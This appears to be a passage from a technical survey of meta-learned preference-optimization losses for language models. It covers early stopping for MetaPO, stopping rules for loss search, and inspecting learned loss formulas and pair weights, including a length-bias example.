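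MetaPO showed no need for early stopping. Over three passes through the data, its validation loss fell from 0.682 to 0.668 while its win rate rose from 48.3% to 51.6%. The loss was never far below the 0.693 of an untrained model, so it would have been a weak guide to when to stop. Choosing when to stop would be harder in runs with several reference models. Wu and Echarghaoui measured accuracy ten times during such runs, and it fell as many as four or five times, so stopping at the first fall would often be too soon.

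A sensible rule is to stop searching over candidate losses when new winners beat the previous best by no more than the variation between repeated runs of the same loss. This saves training runs but risks missing a better loss later in the search.

### Reading the learned loss or weights

Inspecting a loss's formula can reveal faults that no benchmark score shows. Lu and colleagues found DiscoPOP's bump and its missing β this way. Inspection can also suggest new methods. For example, Alfano and colleagues based TA-MPO on what they saw in their evolved losses.

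Li and colleagues examined MetaPO's seven numbers and found that the coefficient on a pair's past volatility is strongly negative, as they intended. They also tried to imitate the learned weights with FocalPO's fixed formula. The best fit explained 62% of the variation, so much of what the outer level learned resembles an existing hand-written rule.

Reading individual pairs is also useful. In one pair, the prompt asks for the capital of France and the label prefers a long, flowery paragraph to "Paris". MetaPO gave this pair a weight of 0.27, apparently because the model had moved far from the reference model, which favoured the short answer. Li and colleagues chose such pairs as illustrations, so these examples don't show how often the rule is right. Comparing the weights of all pairs with the lengths of their chosen answers would check for length bias more systematically.

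Inspection mainly takes a researcher's time, and it gets harder as the outer variable grows. Researchers can misread even seven coefficients. MetaPO's rule uses both a pair's current margin and its average past margin, which are usually similar, so the outer level can shift weight from one coefficient to the other with little effect on the result. With a separate weight for each of 100,000 pairs, there is no formula to read, but researchers can still sort the pairs by weight and look at the highest and lowest.
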